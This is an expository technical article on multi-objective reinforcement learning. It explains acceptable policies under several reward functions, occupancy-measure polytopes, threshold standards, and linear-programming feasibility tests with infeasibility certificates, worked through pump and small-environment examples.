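# When one policy can be acceptable under many reward functions

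## Policies, reward sets and what counts as acceptable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. In its textbook form, a single reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Many practical problems have several reward functions. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir operator who wants to supply irrigation and avoid floods. A fuller lake helps with irrigation but makes floods harder to avoid. In other cases, several people each have their own reward function, or a designer cannot tell which of several candidates captures the real aim.

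Usually no policy is the best under every reward function, but one may still be good enough under all of them. The reward set is the collection of reward functions being considered. Each function has an acceptance threshold, the lowest result that counts as good enough. A policy is acceptable if it meets every threshold, and the reward set with its thresholds is feasible if at least one acceptable policy exists.

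### The model

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states and a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a distribution μ over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the present state and action only, and not on the path that led there. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state, and it is deterministic if it always picks one action per state. The return of a policy under a reward function is

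J(π, r) = (1 − γ) · E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying the discounted sum of rewards by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the return is too.

With n reward functions, a policy has a vector of n returns, one for each function. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) define the multi-objective Markov decision process this way in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. They point out that policies can then no longer always be ranked, because two vectors may each be higher in a different entry, whereas a single return is always higher than, lower than or equal to another.

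The example used throughout is a pump that supplies some farmers. Periods alternate between day and night whatever the pump does, starting with a day, and in each period the pump runs or rests. The farmers' reward function gives 1 for running and 0 for resting. The neighbours' gives −1 for running, because of the noise, and 0 for resting. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the minimum acceptable return be 0.2 for the farmers and −0.8 for the neighbours. A pump that always runs gives the farmers 1 and the neighbours −1, which is too low for the neighbours. A pump that never runs gives both groups 0, which is too low for the farmers. Running only by day gives the farmers about 0.53 and the neighbours about −0.53, so that policy is acceptable to both.

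### Occupancy measures and their polytope

The figure 0.53 is the share of discounted time that falls in the day, and this kind of share is the main tool of the subject. The occupancy measure of a policy records, for every state and action, how much of the discounted time the policy spends taking that action in that state:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Prob(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

These shares add up to 1. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair times its reward. Put that into the definition of the return, swap the order of the two sums, and the result is

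J(π, r) = Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a).

The return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure x. It depends on the policy only through x and on the reward function only through r. If one occupancy measure lies halfway between two others, its return is halfway between theirs under every reward function.

Which lists of numbers are occupancy measures? The time spent in a state has two sources: the process starts there, or it arrives from somewhere else. Hence every occupancy measure satisfies, for each state s,

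Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′), and no entry is negative. The converse holds too. Given numbers that satisfy these conditions, divide x(s, a) by the total for state s to get the probability of a in s (where the total is zero, any choice will do). The policy built in this way has x as its occupancy measure. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the same division to show that memory adds nothing here. Take a policy that consults its whole history, compute its occupancy measure and divide. The memoryless policy that results satisfies the same equations for the state totals, and those equations have only one solution, so it matches the original policy's return under every reward function.

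The linear equations and the ban on negative entries define a polytope, a flat-faced solid in any number of dimensions. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, treat it as the space of all alternatives open to the agent. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies. For the pump, day takes up 10/19 of the discounted time and night 9/19 under every policy, so two numbers identify each point in the polytope: the share u of discounted time spent running by day, from 0 to 10/19, and the share v spent running by night, from 0 to 9/19. The polytope is therefore a rectangle, with corners at "never run", "run by day only", "run by night only" and "always run".

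An acceptance threshold θ for the reward function r is now the linear inequality Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ θ. It keeps only the part of the polytope on one side of a flat boundary. The reward function sets the boundary's tilt, and the threshold sets its position. For the pump, the farmers require u + v ≥ 0.2 and the neighbours require u + v ≤ 0.8. The acceptable policies therefore lie in the band between two parallel lines, which excludes the corners "never run" and "always run". Each further reward function can rule out more policies but cannot add any. For a finite list of reward functions, a linear programme can determine whether any acceptable policies remain.

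Linearity holds for expected returns, so a threshold on them guarantees only average results. A policy can satisfy everyone on average even if each run leaves someone dissatisfied. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, contrasts a commuter, who cares about travel time averaged over months of trips, with a patient who has one chance to choose a treatment. Thresholds on expected return suit the commuter but may serve the patient badly. A requirement on each individual run does not generally cut the polytope with a flat boundary.

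### One policy for all, one policy each, and the Pareto front

Finding one policy that is acceptable under every reward function is different from finding a good policy for each. An agent that needs only a policy for each can wait until it learns which reward function applies and then choose. Roijers and colleagues describe a transport system that trades delay against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes every day. Planning afresh each morning may take too long, so the planner prepares a coverage set in advance, which contains a best policy for every possible weighting of the objectives. An agent that can choose this way always has an acceptable policy, provided that each reward function's threshold can be met by some policy. Even under that condition, an agent that must commit to one policy before it knows the reward function, or that faces all the reward functions together,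 may have no acceptable policy.

Nor does a coverage set necessarily contain the policy that such an agent needs. In a mining example from Roijers and colleagues one site yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and a third yields both but less in total. Put numbers to it: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), with a threshold of 0.4 for each mineral. Whatever weights the two minerals get, the larger weight is at least 0.5, so one of the specialised sites always beats the mixed one. The coverage set for weighted sums consists of two unacceptable policies, and the acceptable site is missing from it. (A company free to toss a coin between the specialised sites would average 0.5 of each mineral, which is one reason why it matters whether policies may randomise.)

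Research on problems with several objectives mostly looks for Pareto-optimal policies. A policy dominates another if its return is at least as high under every reward function and strictly higher under at least one, and a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. This criterion may not narrow the choice at all. In the pump example, whatever the farmers gain the neighbours lose, so no policy dominates any other and all of them are Pareto-optimal, including "never run". An acceptable policy need not be Pareto-optimal, since it may meet all its thresholds and still be dominated. But if a finite reward set is feasible, at least one acceptable policy is Pareto-optimal. Such a policy can be found by starting from any acceptable policy and maximising the sum of the returns without letting any single return fall.

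The simplest solution would be a policy that is optimal under every reward function. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) remark in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that in general no such policy exists, because the reward functions differ and often conflict. Each reward function reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope, or along a whole face if there are ties, so a common optimum exists only if the corners or faces for all the reward functions share a point. Two reward functions chosen independently will usually have their maxima at different corners.

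Different reward functions can still have the same optimal policy. In an example from Szepesvári, an agent starts in a left-hand state, where staying gives a reward of 0, and can move permanently to a right-hand state, where every step gives a reward of 1. The two reward functions differ only in the reward for the move itself, which is 1 under the first and −1 under the second. Whether they have the same optimal policy depends on the discount factor γ. With returns scaled by 1 − γ, moving at once has a return of 1 under the first and −(1 − γ) + γ, or 2γ − 1, under the second, while staying has a return of 0 under both. If γ is below one half, the agent should move under the first reward function and stay under the second. If γ is above one half, it should move under both, because the later rewards outweigh the initial −1.

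### Four standards of acceptability

So far the thresholds have been taken as given. There are four common ways to set them, and each yields a minimum return for each reward function, so the cuts are still flat. The four ways differ in where the cuts fall, what one must know to place them, and whether the cuts move when a reward function is expressed in other units. Changing units here means multiplying the reward function by a positive number a and adding a constant b. Every return then becomes a times the old return plus b, so the order of the policies stays the same.

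The simplest standard requires a policy to earn at least a fixed return θ. Checking a policy requires only its own return, so records of past runs can be enough. The standard suits rewards measured in real units, such as money or lost data packets. If the rewards are rescaled, θ must be rescaled in the same way to keep the standard equivalent. This is also the only one of the four standards that can be impossible to meet under a single reward function, because a designer can set θ above the best return that any policy achieves.

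A policy meets a maximum-regret standard under a reward function if its regret is at most some ε. Regret is the best possible return under that reward function minus the policy's return. Finding the best returns requires solving one ordinary single-reward problem for each reward function. Adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change regret, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes every regret ten times as large, so the same ε becomes ten times as strict.

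A minimum relative return removes this dependence, because relative return does not change when a reward function is rescaled. To compute it, we rescale each reward function so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. A policy is acceptable if it scores at least ρ. The threshold therefore lies a fraction ρ of the way from the worst return to the best, and finding it requires solving two problems per reward function, one for each of those returns. Alamdari and colleagues normalise reward functions in this way and exclude those under which all policies do equally well, for which the score would be zero divided by zero.

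Rank is the share of all policies that a policy beats. Because a polytope contains infinitely many policies, Alamdari and colleagues measure this share by volume, so a policy's rank is the probability that an occupancy measure drawn uniformly from the polytope has a lower return. Rank requires more knowledge than the other standards because computing it requires the volume of the polytope after a cut, which is approximated by random sampling in high dimensions. However, Alamdari and colleagues prove guarantees on the rank that one policy can offer every party.

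A policy that runs the pump with probability 0.75 in every period, day and night, has a return of 0.75 under the farmers' reward function, because the pump runs for that share of the time. A second reward function is a tariff that pays the owner 0.6 for running the pump and 0.5 for resting it. The tariff equals the farmers' reward function times 0.1, plus 0.5, so both rank all policies in the same order.

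| Measure of the policy | Farmers (1 or 0) | Tariff (0.6 or 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.75 | 0.575 |
| Regret | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Relative return | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rank | 0.875 | 0.875 |

We can find this policy's rank by comparing areas. The rectangle has an area of 90/361, or about 0.249. The policies better than this one fill a triangle at the "always run" corner. Two of its sides have length 0.25, so its area is about 0.031, which is about one eighth of the rectangle.

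Suppose one standard allows a regret of at most 0.1 and another requires a relative return of at least 0.7. Under the farmers' reward function, the policy fails the first standard but meets the second. Under the tariff, it meets both. Returns vary so little under the tariff that every policy meets the regret standard, since even the worst policy, never running the pump, has a regret of exactly 0.1. Relative return and rank can also give different results. If each must reach 0.8, the policy fails on relative return and passes on rank. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the distribution of returns across the polytope always has a single peak and thins out on either side, so a policy that is three quarters of the way to the best can easily outrank far more than three quarters of the others.

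Which standard to choose depends mainly on where the reward functions come from. A reward function inferred from someone's behaviour has no natural scale. As Alamdari and colleagues stress, rescaled versions of it produce the same optimal policy, so we cannot tell them apart by observing behaviour. A fixed return or a cap on regret therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Economists have long had the same worry about comparing utilities between people. Where the units are real, however, the two invariant standards lose information, because they give a party that stands to lose a tenth of a euro the same weight as one that stands to lose a thousand euros.

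The invariant standards also have weaknesses. Relative return and rank can both improve for the same policy after changes to the pump that don't help the farmers. Suppose the pump has a third action, flooding the fields, with a reward of −9 under the farmers' reward function. No sensible policy would use it, but it lowers the worst return to −9 and so raises the unchanged policy's relative return from 0.75 to 0.975. The policy now easily meets a standard of 0.9 that it used to fail, although its regret is still 0.25. Rank changes even if the pump is instead given an exact duplicate of its off switch. More of the polytope then corresponds to resting than to running, and the share of it that the same policy beats rises from 87.5% to about 99%.

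### Where the idea comes from

The oldest formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises one reward function subject to thresholds on the others. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) characterises the occupancy measures and vectors of returns that policies can achieve, and reduces the problem to a linear programme. Linear programming was already used for decision processes with a single reward, an approach that Borkar's *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes* credits to Manne. Extra constraints are easy to add to a linear programme but hard to handle with the step-by-step methods of dynamic programming. If the thresholds are kept but there is no reward function to maximise, the task becomes a feasibility problem, which is the same as finding an acceptable policy when the required returns are fixed.

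Mannor and Shimkin (2004), in *A Geometric Approach to Multi-Criterion Reinforcement Learning*, define the agent's goal as a target set, a region in which its vector of average rewards must end up. They note that the agent then has to satisfy constraints rather than optimise. For example, a regulator may have to keep the temperature within one degree of a set point, or a network may have to guarantee a minimum bandwidth and a maximum rate of loss. They connect this idea with Herbert Simon's account of human decisions, in which people seldom optimise and mostly take the first option that meets an aspiration level set beforehand.

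In their survey of multi-objective decision-making, Roijers and colleagues set constraints aside because a constrained objective has absolute priority, so any policy that breaks a constraint ranks below any policy that keeps them all. They focus instead on coverage sets and Pareto fronts, from which a user later chooses. Hayes and colleagues, in another survey, are wary of stopping at "acceptable". They describe engineers who repeatedly adjust a single reward function until the resulting behaviour is acceptable, and object that the result can be arbitrarily far from the best available compromise. For example, a wet clutch should engage both fast and smoothly. A first study of clutch control got acceptable results from one combined reward, but a later study that tried several combinations found better policies. The objection is fair to trial and error, but it has less force against thresholds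 set deliberately, because whoever sets them has already said what suffices. Rodriguez-Soto still finds no universal notion of the best policy under several objectives in 2026, and notes that some ways of combining the objectives have no optimal policy at all, even with finitely many states and actions.

The phrase "set of acceptable policies" comes from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They ask whether rewards can express any task a designer has in mind, and one of their definitions of a task is a list of the deterministic policies the designer would accept. A reward function realises the list in the strict sense if all policies on it are optimal and no others are. In a looser sense, the listed policies need only meet the maximum-regret standard, with regret of at most some ε, but every other policy must do worse than all of them.

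For some lists of acceptable policies, no reward function makes every policy on the list beat every policy off it. The smallest example from Abel and colleagues has two states and two actions, which can be illustrated with the pump. Suppose the designer accepts "run by day only" and "run by night only" but rejects running all the time and never running. Under any reward function, the returns of the two accepted policies add up to the same total as those of the two rejected ones, because each pair contains one day of running, one day of rest, one night of running and one night of rest. The accepted policies therefore cannot both beat both of the rejected ones. In a grid world, the task "always move in the same direction", with any direction allowed, fails in a similar way. Abel and colleagues also drew random lists, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and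 three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the lists had no suitable reward function. The share of lists that had one fell as the policies on a list became less alike.

### From policies back to thresholds

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks whether several reward functions with return thresholds can separate good policies from bad ones when a single reward function cannot. Miura starts from a finite list of good policies and a finite list of bad ones, then searches for reward functions and thresholds such that every good policy meets all the thresholds and every bad policy misses at least one. This reverses the feasibility problem, in which the reward functions and thresholds are given and the search is for a policy.

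Reward functions with thresholds can separate the good policies from the bad ones exactly when no bad policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of the good policies. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so if a bad policy were such an average, its return under any reward function would be the same average of the good policies' returns. Those returns all meet the threshold, so the bad policy's return would too. Conversely, if a bad policy lies outside the region formed by all weighted averages of the good ones, a flat boundary separates it from that region, and this boundary defines a reward function and a threshold. One reward function per bad policy is therefore enough, and often fewer will do. A single reward function suffices only under the stricter condition that the region formed by the good policies does not overlap the one formed in the same way by the bad policies.

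On the pump's rectangle, the two accepted policies sit at opposite corners, and so do the two rejected ones. The diagonals cross in the middle, so one threshold cannot separate the pairs. Several thresholds can, because neither rejected corner lies on the accepted diagonal. Miura's own solution for the two-state example uses a reward function and its negative, with the same thresholds as the farmers and their neighbours, 0.2 and −0.8 (2 and −8 in Miura's units, which omit the factor 1 − γ).

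The same argument covers every list of deterministic policies, since each is at a corner and a corner is never an average of other points. Miura requires only that no good policy share its occupancy measure with a bad one, as happens when two policies differ only in a state that neither visits. The result guarantees that suitable reward functions exist, but the bound on their number is the number of bad policies, and an environment with 20 states and two actions already has more than a million deterministic policies. Miura also gives no algorithm for checking the conditions.

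The thresholds separate only the policies on the lists. If a fair coin toss decides whether the pump runs in each period, the policy's occupancy measure is at the centre of the rectangle, midway between "run by day only" and "run by night only". This policy therefore meets any thresholds that both of these meet, although it follows neither schedule. A designer who wants the pump to follow exactly one of the two schedules, no matter which, cannot express this through thresholds on expected return, however many reward functions the set contains, unless the agent has to follow a deterministic policy.

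## Testing a finite list of reward functions

We found the acceptable policies for the pump by drawing two lines across a rectangle. The polytope of an environment with a thousand states can't be drawn, but the same kind of inequalities describe it, and a computer can handle them all at once. If we know the transition probabilities and have a finite list of reward functions, we can solve one linear programme to find out whether the list is feasible. The solution contains an acceptable policy if the list is feasible, and a short proof that no such policy exists if it isn't.

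### The linear programme and its margin

A linear programme maximises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns here are the entries x(s, a) of an occupancy measure and one extra number t. For reward functions r₁, …, rₙ with thresholds θ₁, …, θₙ, the programme is to maximise t subject to

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′) for every state s,

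Σ x(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) ≥ θᵢ + t for every reward function rᵢ,

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

The equations, called flow constraints, and the requirement that no entry be negative define the polytope. Each reward function adds an inequality requiring its return to exceed its threshold by at least t. The largest possible t is the margin. The list is feasible if the margin is zero or positive. A margin of −0.02 means that every policy falls at least 0.02 short of some threshold.

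The value of t shows how close the decision was, whereas checking only whether any x satisfies the constraints would give a yes or no. The programme with t always has a solution, because any policy satisfies the inequalities once t is low enough. The pump's margin is 0.3, achieved by running it for half of the discounted time. The farmers then get 0.5 against a threshold of 0.2, and the neighbours get −0.5 against a threshold of −0.8.

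Each additional reward function adds only one constraint. For an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, judged by 5 reward functions, the programme has 10,001 unknowns and 1,005 constraints, not counting the requirement that no entry of x be negative. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the same programme for an agent that knows only that its true reward function is on a finite list, and that wants the highest return it can guarantee. That version has no thresholds, but they can be added by subtracting θᵢ from every entry of rᵢ. Since the entries of x sum to 1, this lowers every policy's return under rᵢ by exactly θᵢ, and the guaranteed return under the shifted rewards is the margin.

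The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is x(s, a) divided by the total for that state, as before. The unknowns are the x(s, a) rather than the policy's probabilities because the return is not linear in those probabilities. As *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) points out, this is because the chance of reaching a state depends on the product of the probabilities of earlier choices. Grand-Clément knows of no linear programme for decision processes that has the policy as its unknown.

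The resulting policy may randomise, but it needs to do so in only a limited way. Some solution always lies at a corner of the feasible set, where the number of non-zero unknowns can't exceed the number of constraints. Since t and one action for each visited state are among those unknowns, at most n − 1 additional actions are possible. With two reward functions, the policy therefore needs to randomise in at most one state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves a related limit for long-run average costs: a mixture of at most K deterministic policies can produce any Pareto-optimal outcome for K objectives.

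The programme takes the thresholds as given, so under a regret or relative-return standard one must first solve each reward function separately to find them. (Maximising −rᵢ gives the worst return.) Under a regret standard, if the thresholds are set to the best returns, the margin is the negative of the minimax regret, so a single run of the programme gives the smallest ε for which the list is feasible.

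### Example A: one state and three actions

*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) describes an environment with one state, three actions and two reward functions. Action 1 has the reward pair (1, 0), action 2 has (0, 1) and action 3 has (0.6, 0.6). When both reward functions count equally, action 3 is best, and choosing randomly between actions 1 and 2 can't match it, whatever the probabilities. Wang uses this example to show that the best policies for the separate reward functions may not suffice for a mixture of them.

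With only one state, the occupancy measure consists of the probabilities of the three actions. The flow constraint requires only that they add up to 1, and the discount factor has no effect. The table shows the linear programme's results for three pairs of thresholds.

| Thresholds | Margin | Policy that attains it | Its returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | always action 3 | (0.6, 0.6) |
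| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.02 | action 1 with probability 0.3, otherwise action 3 | (0.72, 0.42) |
| (0.7, 0.5) | −0.02 | action 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise action 3 | (0.68, 0.48) |

Action 3 alone meets the thresholds (0.5, 0.5). For (0.7, 0.4), no single action meets both thresholds, so an acceptable policy has to randomise. A policy that takes action 1 with probability q and action 3 otherwise has returns of 0.6 + 0.4q under reward 1 and 0.6 − 0.6q under reward 2. It meets the first threshold when q is at least 1/4 and the second when q is at most 1/3. The linear programme gives q = 0.3, where both returns exceed their thresholds by the same amount.

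If we raise the threshold for reward 2 to 0.5, q can be at most 1/6, but reward 1 still requires q to be at least 1/4, so no mixture of actions 1 and 3 works. We haven't yet ruled out mixtures that include action 2, and a larger environment would have too many combinations to check one by one. We need an argument that covers all policies at once.

### Certificates of infeasibility

Weighting reward 1 by 0.6 and reward 2 by 0.4 gives a combined reward of 0.6 for action 1, 0.4 for action 2 and 0.6 for action 3, so no policy can have a weighted return above 0.60. A policy that met both thresholds would have a weighted return of at least 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62, so no such policy exists. These weights are a certificate of infeasibility that anyone can check by hand.

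The argument works for any environment and any list. Take weights w₁, …, wₙ that are not negative and add up to 1, and let r_w be the weighted reward function Σ wᵢ rᵢ, which is a member of the reward hull. A policy's smallest surplus over the thresholds can't exceed the weighted average of its surpluses. That average is the policy's return under r_w minus the weighted threshold Σ wᵢ θᵢ. Writing J*(r_w) for the best return that any policy has under r_w, we get

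margin ≤ J*(r_w) − Σ wᵢ θᵢ.

Every choice of weights thus sets an upper limit on the margin. If the limit is negative for some choice, the list is infeasible.

Conversely, if a list is infeasible, there are always weights that prove it. The vectors of returns that policies can achieve form a polytope, because they depend linearly on the occupancy measure. Adding every vector that is no higher in any entry than an achievable one produces a larger set, which contains exactly the threshold vectors that some policy meets. This set is still convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) uses a standard theorem about such sets. If the vector of thresholds lies outside the set, a flat boundary separates the two, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary gives the weights. None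 of the weights can be negative, because the set extends downwards without limit in every entry.

Linear programming finds the best weights automatically. Every linear programme has a dual, a second programme whose unknowns are multipliers for the constraints of the original. Here there is a multiplier wᵢ for each reward function and a multiplier v(s) for each state's flow constraint. The dual is to minimise

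(1 − γ) Σ μ(s) v(s) − Σ wᵢ θᵢ

subject to

v(s) ≥ Σ wᵢ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every state s and action a,

with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. For fixed weights, the inequalities force v(s) to be at least the best discounted sum of weighted reward from state s, so the smallest value of the first term is J*(r_w). The dual therefore looks for the weights with the lowest limit on the margin. By the duality theorem of linear programming, its minimum equals the original maximum:

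margin = min over w of [ J*(r_w) − Σ wᵢ θᵢ ].

A list of reward functions is infeasible exactly when, for some nonnegative weights, the best return on the weighted reward is smaller than the weighted threshold. These weights certify infeasibility, and most solvers report them as multipliers along with the solution, so obtaining the certificate takes no extra computation. If the thresholds come from a regret or relative-return standard, each threshold can be met on its own. A certificate must then put positive weight on at least two reward functions, and it proves that those reward functions conflict.

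The weights also show how sensitive the verdict is to the thresholds. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, observe that a solution of the dual still satisfies the dual's constraints after the thresholds change, because the thresholds appear only in the quantity the dual minimises. They study problems that maximise one reward function and set thresholds on the others, but the observation carries over to the margin. In example A, the thresholds (0.7, 0.4) have a margin of 0.02 and the same weights, 0.6 and 0.4. Raising the threshold for reward 2 by 0.1 lowers the margin by at least 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The new margin is therefore −0.02 or less, so we know the new list is infeasible without having to solve the problem again.

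A proof is useful even after the solver has given an answer, because software has bugs. Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, note that people have found bugs in model checkers, the programs engineers use to verify probabilistic systems. They want each verdict to come with evidence that a separate, much simpler program can check. A typical query is whether one policy can serve every request with probability above 0.9 while keeping the probability of failure below 0.01. To check a certificate of infeasibility, one substitutes v and w into the dual's inequalities and confirms that the final number is negative. The check is valid however v and w were found, even if they are not the best possible.

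The occupancy measure x is the evidence that a list is feasible. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) compares this with providing only the policy, which leaves the recipient to compute what the policy achieves. With x, the recipient only has to check linear inequalities.

A certificate covers every policy that chooses actions based on the states and actions so far, even one with unlimited memory, but it does not cover an agent that also sees its rewards as it acts. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, where either action 1 always gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives 0, or the reverse. An agent that can't see rewards can't guarantee a return above 0.5, which can be proved by weighting the two reward functions equally. An agent that sees them can pick its first action at random, learn from the reward which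 case holds, and choose correctly from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected return is 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95 in both cases. Seeing rewards helps here because the reward functions are competing guesses and only one is true. It would not help an agent that has two users with opposite wishes, because both reward functions would apply throughout.

### Using a single-reward solver

For fixed weights, J*(r_w) is the optimal return in an ordinary problem with one reward function. Grand-Clément derives this from the linearity of expected returns, which means that the weighted sum of a policy's expected returns equals its expected return under the weighted reward. Any program that solves single-reward problems exactly can therefore test a list of reward functions. The test runs the program on r_w, compares the result with the weighted threshold, and stops if the result is smaller.

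This leaves the choice of weights. Forejt and colleagues choose them step by step, and the method for testing thresholds comes down to a loop:

1. Choose weights, solve the problem for the weighted reward, and record the returns of the resulting policy under each reward function.
2. If the best weighted return is below the weighted threshold, stop: the list is infeasible.
3. If some weighted average of the recorded return vectors meets every threshold, stop: the list is feasible.
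4. Otherwise choose weights under which the thresholds score higher than every recorded vector, and solve again.

Steps 3 and 4 use only the recorded vectors, so the computation they need doesn't depend on the number of states. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (2020) describes the same kind of search. The recorded vectors show which thresholds are certainly achievable, and each solved problem identifies a region of thresholds that certainly aren't. The search ends when the thresholds being tested fall into either group.

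In example A with the infeasible thresholds (0.7, 0.5), the test starts with equal weights. The best weighted return, from action 3, equals the weighted threshold of 0.6, and the recorded vector (0.6, 0.6) misses the threshold for reward 1, so there is no verdict. Putting all the weight on reward 1 leads to action 1 and the vector (1, 0), and there is still no verdict. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give both recorded vectors a score of 0.60 and the thresholds a score of 0.62. Solving with these weights confirms that no policy scores above 0.60, so no policy can meet both thresholds. A coarse grid of weights could easily have missed this, since only weights on reward 1 strictly between 0.5 and 0.625 prove infeasibility.

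The loop always ends. If a solve doesn't show that the thresholds are infeasible, its policy scores at least as high as the thresholds, which score higher than everything recorded so far, so its vector must be new. The solver can always return a deterministic policy, and there are only finitely many of those. The number of rounds could still be large, but the method has been fast in practice. Forejt and colleagues tested it on probabilities of reaching a target and on total rewards, using value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its successors. On their benchmarks it was up to 150 times faster than linear programming and could handle models more than ten times as large.

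A policy that solves the weighted problem may not be acceptable, even when the weights are the best ones and an acceptable policy exists. For example, with thresholds (0.7, 0.4) and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, actions 1 and 3 tie at 0.60. A solver will return one of them, and each misses a threshold. The acceptable policy is a mixture, which step 3 finds but a single solve does not.

The other mistake is to infer infeasibility from the failure of a solver that isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. A policy trained by trial and error might reach 0.58 on the weighted reward when the best possible is 0.65, so it would miss a weighted threshold of 0.62 that another policy could meet. Proving infeasibility requires an upper limit on what any policy can achieve. Value iteration can provide one. If one more update would change no state's value by more than δ, the best return is within δ of the current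 estimate, which is the average of the values over starting states, multiplied by 1 − γ. With a threshold of 0.62, an estimate of 0.60 would prove infeasibility only if δ were below 0.02.

### Example B: two states

Example A has no dynamics. Example B has two states, A and B, and the agent starts in state A. In each state it can stay or switch, and both actions always succeed. Reward 1 gives 1 for every step in state A, reward 2 gives 1 for every step in state B, and γ is 0.9.

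Let x be the share of discounted time the agent spends in A. The return is then x under reward 1 and 1 − x under reward 2. The first step is always in A and has a weight of 0.1, so x ranges from 0.1 (switch at once and stay in B) to 1 (never leave A). The best returns are therefore 1 for reward 1 and 0.9 for reward 2.

If a policy is acceptable when it gets at least half of each best return, the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.45, so x must lie between 0.5 and 0.55. The margin is the largest t for which some x satisfies both x ≥ 0.5 + t and 1 − x ≥ 0.45 + t. Adding these inequalities gives 1 ≥ 0.95 + 2t, so t is at most 0.025, and x = 0.525 attains it. Adding them also weights the two reward functions equally. Under that weighted reward, every step is worth 0.5 and all policies tie, so a solver could return any policy.

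One way to reach the required range is to leave A with some probability p at each step and then stay in B for good. Each further step in A is worth 0.9 times the one before and happens with probability 1 − p, so

x = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − p)) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9p).

Setting x to 0.55 gives p = 1/11, and 0.5 gives p = 1/9. The policy is acceptable for any probability between these values. The programme does not use p as its unknown because x is not linear in p.

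The linear programme's flow constraints give the same answer. The time spent in state A equals 0.1 plus 0.9 times the time spent on actions that lead to A. If the agent never leaves B, the only such action is staying in A. With x = 0.525, the time spent on staying in A is (0.525 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.472, which leaves about 0.053 for switching. The probability of leaving A is therefore 0.053/0.525, or about 0.1.

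The occupancy measure just found is a mixture of "never leave", with a weight of about 0.47, and "leave at once", with a weight of about 0.53. To turn this mixture into a single policy, multiply each policy's weight by the time it spends in the state, as in the formula Luo and Pappas give for long-run averages. "Never leave" spends ten times as much discounted time in A as "leave at once" does, so the weighted values are 0.472 × 1 and 0.528 × 0.1. Their ratio is about nine to one, which again means leaving with probability 0.1 at each step. An easy mistake is to use the original weight and leave with probability 0.53 at each step, which would make x only about 0.17, far below the threshold for reward 1. Another correct method is to pick one of the two policies at random with these weights at the start and follow it for the whole run. This gives the same expected returns, but in every run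 one of the rewards is almost or entirely missing.

A policy can also be acceptable without randomising. An agent that switches at every step spends 10/19 of the discounted time in A, about 0.526, and so meets both thresholds. Its smallest surplus is about 0.024, slightly less than the margin of 0.025. The linear programme maximises the smallest surplus, but someone who prefers a simpler policy may find one that is nearly as good.

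### Close calls, units and starting states

Example B becomes a borderline case if we change the standard slightly, to a relative return of at least one half. Reward 1 ranges from 0.1 to 1, so its threshold is now the midpoint, 0.55. Reward 2 ranges from 0 to 0.9, so its threshold stays at 0.45. Only x = 0.55 satisfies both, with a margin of zero. The list is feasible, but raising either threshold by even a billionth would make it infeasible. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't store 0.55 exactly, so rounding alone may determine whether a program reports the list as feasible.

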